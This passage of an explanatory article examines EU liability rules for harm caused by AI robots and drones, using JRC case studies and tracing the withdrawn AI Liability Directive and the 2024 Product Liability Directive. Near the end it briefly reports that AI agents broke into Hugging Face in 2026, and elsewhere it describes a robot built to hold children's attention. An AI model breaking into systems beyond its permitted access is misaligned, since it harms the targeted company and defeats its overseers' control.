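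A victim cannot count on an official investigation for evidence. The NTSB declined to investigate when an MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Texas in November 2025, although the US aviation regulator did investigate. An Irish delivery drone hit a building in June 2023, but the AAIU did not publish its *Final Report* (2026) until April 2026. US law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits, though a separate factual report may be admissible. The AAIU likewise considers it inappropriate to use its reports to determine liability.

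### The classroom robots

The study's last case is set in a mainstream primary school that has decided to admit more autistic pupils but lacks the staff to support them individually. The head hires a company to provide one robot per class. Each robot is about 1.30 metres tall and has arms for gesturing, a tablet, and software that recognises speech, faces and emotions. During lessons, it works only with autistic pupils on their social skills. In free time, any pupil can ask to interact with it in certain areas. It learns from these interactions and adapts its social behaviour to each child.

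Fernández-Llorca and colleagues describe three ways in which a child could be harmed. In one, the robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin, hits the child and breaks their glasses. The family could sue the manufacturer over a defective robot, and would need to prove that the robot hit a child it should have avoided. A negligence claim against the provider of the perception software would depend on whether carelessness, for example in choosing the training data, caused the robot not to perceive the child.

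Bias is easier to prove than many other flaws, because an expert can measure it across many images without explaining any single output. Suppose the software misses 2 in every 1,000 children with lighter skin and 20 in every 1,000 with darker skin, under the same conditions. If it detected darker-skinned children as well as lighter-skinned ones, 18 of those 20 misses would not have happened. The probability that the bias explains this particular miss is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. That would satisfy a court whose standard of proof is "more likely than not", and might satisfy a court with a stricter standard. The expert could add that the robot has sonar, which does not depend on skin colour.

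In another scenario, an autistic child moves unexpectedly and the robot hits the child. The family could again sue the manufacturer, or claim that the provider of the planning software or of the educational programme was negligent. The study warns that the expert would find it hard to rule out inappropriate behaviour by the children or their supervisors. Such behaviour is a weak defence when the robot was sold to work with autistic pupils in a primary school. A provider that had not tested how the robot responds to sudden movements would have neglected one of the most obvious risks.

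### Learning after the sale

The defendants' better argument is that the robot changed after they supplied it. Its behaviour now also depends on the children it has interacted with, and courts may find that the provider could not have foreseen those children or the data the robot collected from them. The manufacturer could also use the defence in the 1985 Product Liability Directive for defects that arise after the sale. The study notes that an expert group set up by the Commission recommended in 2019 that producers of such systems lose the separate defence for undiscoverable defects.

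To find out when the robot became unsafe, the expert needs a copy of the software as sold and another from the day of the accident. She runs the same recorded scene through both. If both versions fail to detect the child, the flaw was there from the start. If only the later version fails, the robot learned the flaw in the classroom. Without the earlier copy, she can prove that the robot failed but not whether it was sold with the flaw.

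The provider might still be liable for a flaw the robot learned in the classroom. The study assumes that regulators would allow a robot to learn only within limits. It could learn to speak more softly to a nervous child, for example, but not in ways that made it fail to notice a child. If its learning did affect collision avoidance, the provider had failed to keep it within those limits, and the family could use that failure as evidence of negligence or a defect. The provider could have foreseen that unrestricted learning was dangerous without foreseeing which child the robot would hit.

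According to the study, a claim against the school is unlikely to succeed, because the robot was meant to work without a teacher's supervision and the school had hired a company to provide the service. A claim against that company is possible if it ignored the instructions for supervising the robot. This reasoning is less convincing for harm that develops over months in front of the school's staff than for a sudden blow, which a teacher could hardly have prevented.

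### A child who comes to depend on the robot

In the remaining scenario, a neurotypical child regularly spends free time with the robot. The robot is designed to sustain the interaction, so it adapts to whatever keeps the child comfortable. The child comes to prefer it to other people and develops a medically recognised condition, such as depression or addictive behaviour. In the Commission's version, the robot's limited and predictable responses also hold back the child's social development.

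The family would have to prove the illness, its cause, and either a defect or negligence by the manufacturer, one of the software providers or the company running the service. The defect or negligence may be the easiest to prove. The goal of sustaining interaction should appear in the design documents, and a provider that builds a robot to hold children's attention can foresee that some children may become too absorbed in it. A daily time limit would be a simple precaution. The family could also ask who decided to open a robot designed for autistic pupils to the whole school.

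Proving that the robot caused the illness is much harder. The Commission conceded in a 2022 footnote that the risk was not based on existing scientific results, because no long-term study of children and robots had examined it. The JRC was interested in carrying out such a study. The scenario therefore began as a plausible hypothesis, with much less evidence to support it than there is for the risk of a robot running into something.

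Even under the English standard, the family could win on statistics alone only if a study found that frequent use of the robot more than doubled the risk of depression. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 pupils develop depression without a robot, and 150 in every 1,000 do so if they use one often. By the same calculation as for bias, the probability that the robot caused a frequent user's depression is 1 − 100/150, or about 33%. The family would then lose unless it had other evidence, such as symptoms that began with heavy use and eased when the robot was removed.

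Even a doubled rate could mislead, because lonely children may seek out the robot. Researchers could introduce the robots in randomly chosen schools first and compare the pupils over several years. This difficulty doesn't come from the opacity of the software, since a family that blamed a television programme would face the same problem.

The records would have to be different too. For the stroller, the expert needs the last few minutes of sensor data. A family whose child became ill over two years needs a history of how often the child used the robot and how the robot's behaviour changed, so somebody must have stored months of data about a child at school. The other cases also depend on someone having kept the drone's list of obstacles or the classroom robot's original software, because a court cannot order a company to disclose records it never made.

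## How the cases entered EU law and what the law became

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims for harm involving AI. The main text of the accompanying impact assessment uses the cleaning robot as an example of why such claims are hard to prove. Annex 13, which the Commission wrote with JRC experts, also covers the classroom robots but not the drone.

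The JRC's work therefore reached lawmakers before the preprint came out that November. The Commission clearly used the cases, but there is much less evidence that they changed its policy. It had started preparing in 2018, and an expert group had reported on AI and liability in 2019. In the memorandum to the proposal, the Commission lists that group and three outside studies as its sources of expertise, but not the JRC cases. It says the annex illustrates problems the law was meant to address. One recital (a numbered reason that precedes a law's articles) mentions the difficulty of proving that a specific input caused a specific output. This closely resembles the annex's conclusion about the cleaning robot. The JRC may have contributed that idea, or the Commission's lawyers may have brought it to the JRC.

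The Commission also held a public consultation, in which 74% of 227 respondents agreed that victims could find it difficult to prove fault, defect or causation when an AI system is opaque and complex, and 12% disagreed. Among businesses, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed. When asked whether it could be difficult to link damage from highly autonomous AI to a liable person, 45% of businesses disagreed and 36% agreed. The respondents were self-selected and had no court cases to go by, so the figures measure only their expectations. The business answers are still notable because companies had an interest in denying that there was a problem.

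### What the proposed directive would have changed

The proposal left the definition of fault and the standard of proof to national law. It would have given victims a right to seek evidence and a presumption to fill one gap in their proof.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a provider or operator to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The AI Act requires documentation and logs to be kept for systems in this category. A victim could have sought the order before suing if the company had already refused her request and she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court would have had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. Once a lawsuit had begun, the court could also have ordered a company to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care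 that the evidence was meant to prove.

Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. It had three conditions:

1. The victim had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage.
2. The fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
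3. The victim had proved that the output led to the damage.

In a claim against the provider of a high-risk system, the presumption applied only if the provider had breached an AI Act requirement on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. For other AI systems, it applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

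Suppose the family whose stroller was hit sues the provider of the vision model, and the robot counts as high-risk. Their expert finds that the training images included hardly any strollers in front of busy backgrounds, but cannot show that better images would have made the model detect this one. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that the poor data caused the missed detection. The family would still have had to prove that the training data breached the AI Act and that the missed detection made the robot drive into the stroller, and to persuade the court that the data were reasonably likely to have affected the detection.

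The presumption would not have helped in the earlier example with three possible defendants, because it applies only once a particular company's fault is established. Disclosure could have helped more, because if the operator defied an order to hand over its maintenance records, the court could have presumed that its staff had been careless with the camera.

The HUMAINT study's argument matters for one exception to the presumption. A court could not presume a causal link in a case about a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. According to a recital, the AI Act's documentation and logs might be enough. If the study is right that even full records may not prove causation, a company could have disclosed everything, argued that the presumption no longer applied, and left the victim unable to prove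 her case. A judge who accepted the study's conclusion would have had good reason to apply this exception sparingly.

### Criticism and withdrawal

In the consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. The Commission postponed that question because national traditions differed and the products most likely to need such a rule were not yet widely on the market. It would have reviewed the question seven years after the directive took effect, which was five years after the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

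The Commission also rejected a reversal of the burden of proof, on the grounds that higher liability risks might hamper innovation and discourage companies from adopting AI. Businesses had opposed a reversal too. Yet it would have helped the family with three possible defendants, because each company would have had to disprove its own liability. An innocent company with good records might well have managed this, but an equally innocent one with poor records might have had to pay.

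In September 2024, Parliament's research service published a study that, according to the European Parliament, proposed covering general-purpose AI and other software and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. Parliament's consumer protection committee instead called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the lead Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots were behind that opinion. The EPP emphasised competitiveness and wanted an assessment before any new legislation. This was a reasonable objection, since the EU had only just adopted new product liability rules and nobody knew which claims would fail under them.

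Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, defended it even though he belongs to the EPP. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss argued that a single law could combine 27 national ones, but was willing to drop the proposal if it added no value.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because governments were unlikely to agree, and did so on 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Supporters in Parliament blamed the tech industry's pressure for simpler rules, and Voss warned of a "Wild West". The two explanations are compatible. The Commission had acknowledged in 2022 that long legal traditions made countries reluctant to coordinate in this area, and Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability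 Directive* describes the proposal as precarious from the start. In December 2025, the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Fault-based claims for AI damage therefore generally remain a matter for national law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

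### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a new product liability law at the same time, and that one passed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first sell or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to cover only products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the date to "after 8 December".

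EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Under its recitals, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A victim can sue the maker of the robot, the maker of a defective component, or both. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for defects in that software.

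The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. But Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, rather than as raw sensor logs, for example.

Article 10 adds several rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

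- the defendant does not disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage in question;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume the causal link as well.

Another presumption is close to what the HUMAINT study recommended. It applies when the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. The victim then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a causal link that the victim could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The victim has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the system's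 characteristics cause it.

The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. The recital contrasts it with national standards that often demand a high degree of probability, so the change should matter most in countries with strict standards. The victim who could lose in Paris with an account that is 70% likely to be true should now be able to win there if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult and the manufacturer does not disprove her account.

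### The three accidents under the new directive

The family whose stroller was hit has the clearest case. They can argue that a robot is obviously malfunctioning if it drives into a stationary stroller. If the court agrees, it must presume a defect, and it would probably presume the causal link too, because a collision is typical of a robot that fails to detect obstacles. The €500 threshold is gone, so the family can claim for the stroller. The father's trauma could also qualify if it is medically recognised, although national law decides whether people can claim for harm they suffer through someone else's injury.

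The manufacturer can no longer escape liability by arguing that an update raised the detection threshold after the sale, if it supplied the update or allowed a supplier to do so. It is also liable if the robot is defective because it lacks a safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer supplied the update but the cleaning company failed to install it, the manufacturer may have a defence, unless the robot was already defective when sold. Its liability is not reduced if hackers exploit a defect in the robot's security.

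The drone's malfunction is less obvious, because the child ran towards it suddenly. His family may have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. This presumption suits the end-to-end model well, since an expert may be unable to explain why such a model kept the drone descending. Rerunning the model with the child edited out could still provide good evidence that a defect was likely. The owner of the parked car can also claim compensation, unless the car was used exclusively for work.

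A delivery company that builds drones for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has to disclose its records when sued. If one company builds the drone and another flies it, the family may sue the manufacturer while the operator holds the flight logs. The new directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The withdrawn proposal would have let a court order such disclosure for high-risk systems, if the victim had first made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.

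For the classroom robot, the main change concerns learning after the sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose later if it still controlled the software, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The company that adds the educational software could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot. In the earlier example, the family whose child was hit because of biased perception software could show a 90% probability, which should easily count as likely.

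The child who becomes depressed benefits less from the directive. It expressly covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the type of damage is no longer an obstacle. But in the earlier example, the probability that the robot caused the depression was only about 33%. Without other evidence, the family could not show that a defect was a likely cause, so the presumption would not apply.

Some claims remain outside the directive. If an employee of the cleaning company sends out a safe robot in weather that the instructions forbid, the robot has no defect and the family has only a negligence claim. National rules then govern the burden of proof and access to the records. Companies cannot claim as victims, and discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves justify a claim. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect,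 though countries may restrict this defence. A cleaning robot sold in November 2026 generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it hits a stroller in 2030.

### The dispute over reviving AI liability rules

On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated global AI governance, and the withdrawn directive came up again. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. She pointed out that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes.

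Arba Kokalari of the EPP replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Kokalari also argued that Europe could not shape global rules without leading in AI development. Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal for the Commission, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

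The new directive makes software manufacturers liable on the same basis as the maker of a phone charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive covers only products on the market or in service, which may exclude a model still in testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use the directive in any case, because it is a company.

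Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with compensation. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish violations without compensating victims. The Commission made the same point about the AI Act in 2022, when it proposed separate liability rules.

The AI Act can still help victims indirectly through the records it requires, but those records will take longer to become available. Parliament approved a package to simplify the Act in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that governments gave their final approval the same month. Kokalari was one of the lawmakers who led the work on the package. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems, so the new product liability rules will start before those duties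 do.

Under the directive's recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, a manufacturer whose robot keeps no log does not breach that duty. This matters less to the stroller's family, who can rely on a witness and an obvious malfunction, than to the family of the autistic child who moved suddenly and was hit by the classroom robot. Missing records may help the child's family show that proof is excessively difficult, but the family still needs some other evidence that a defect was likely.
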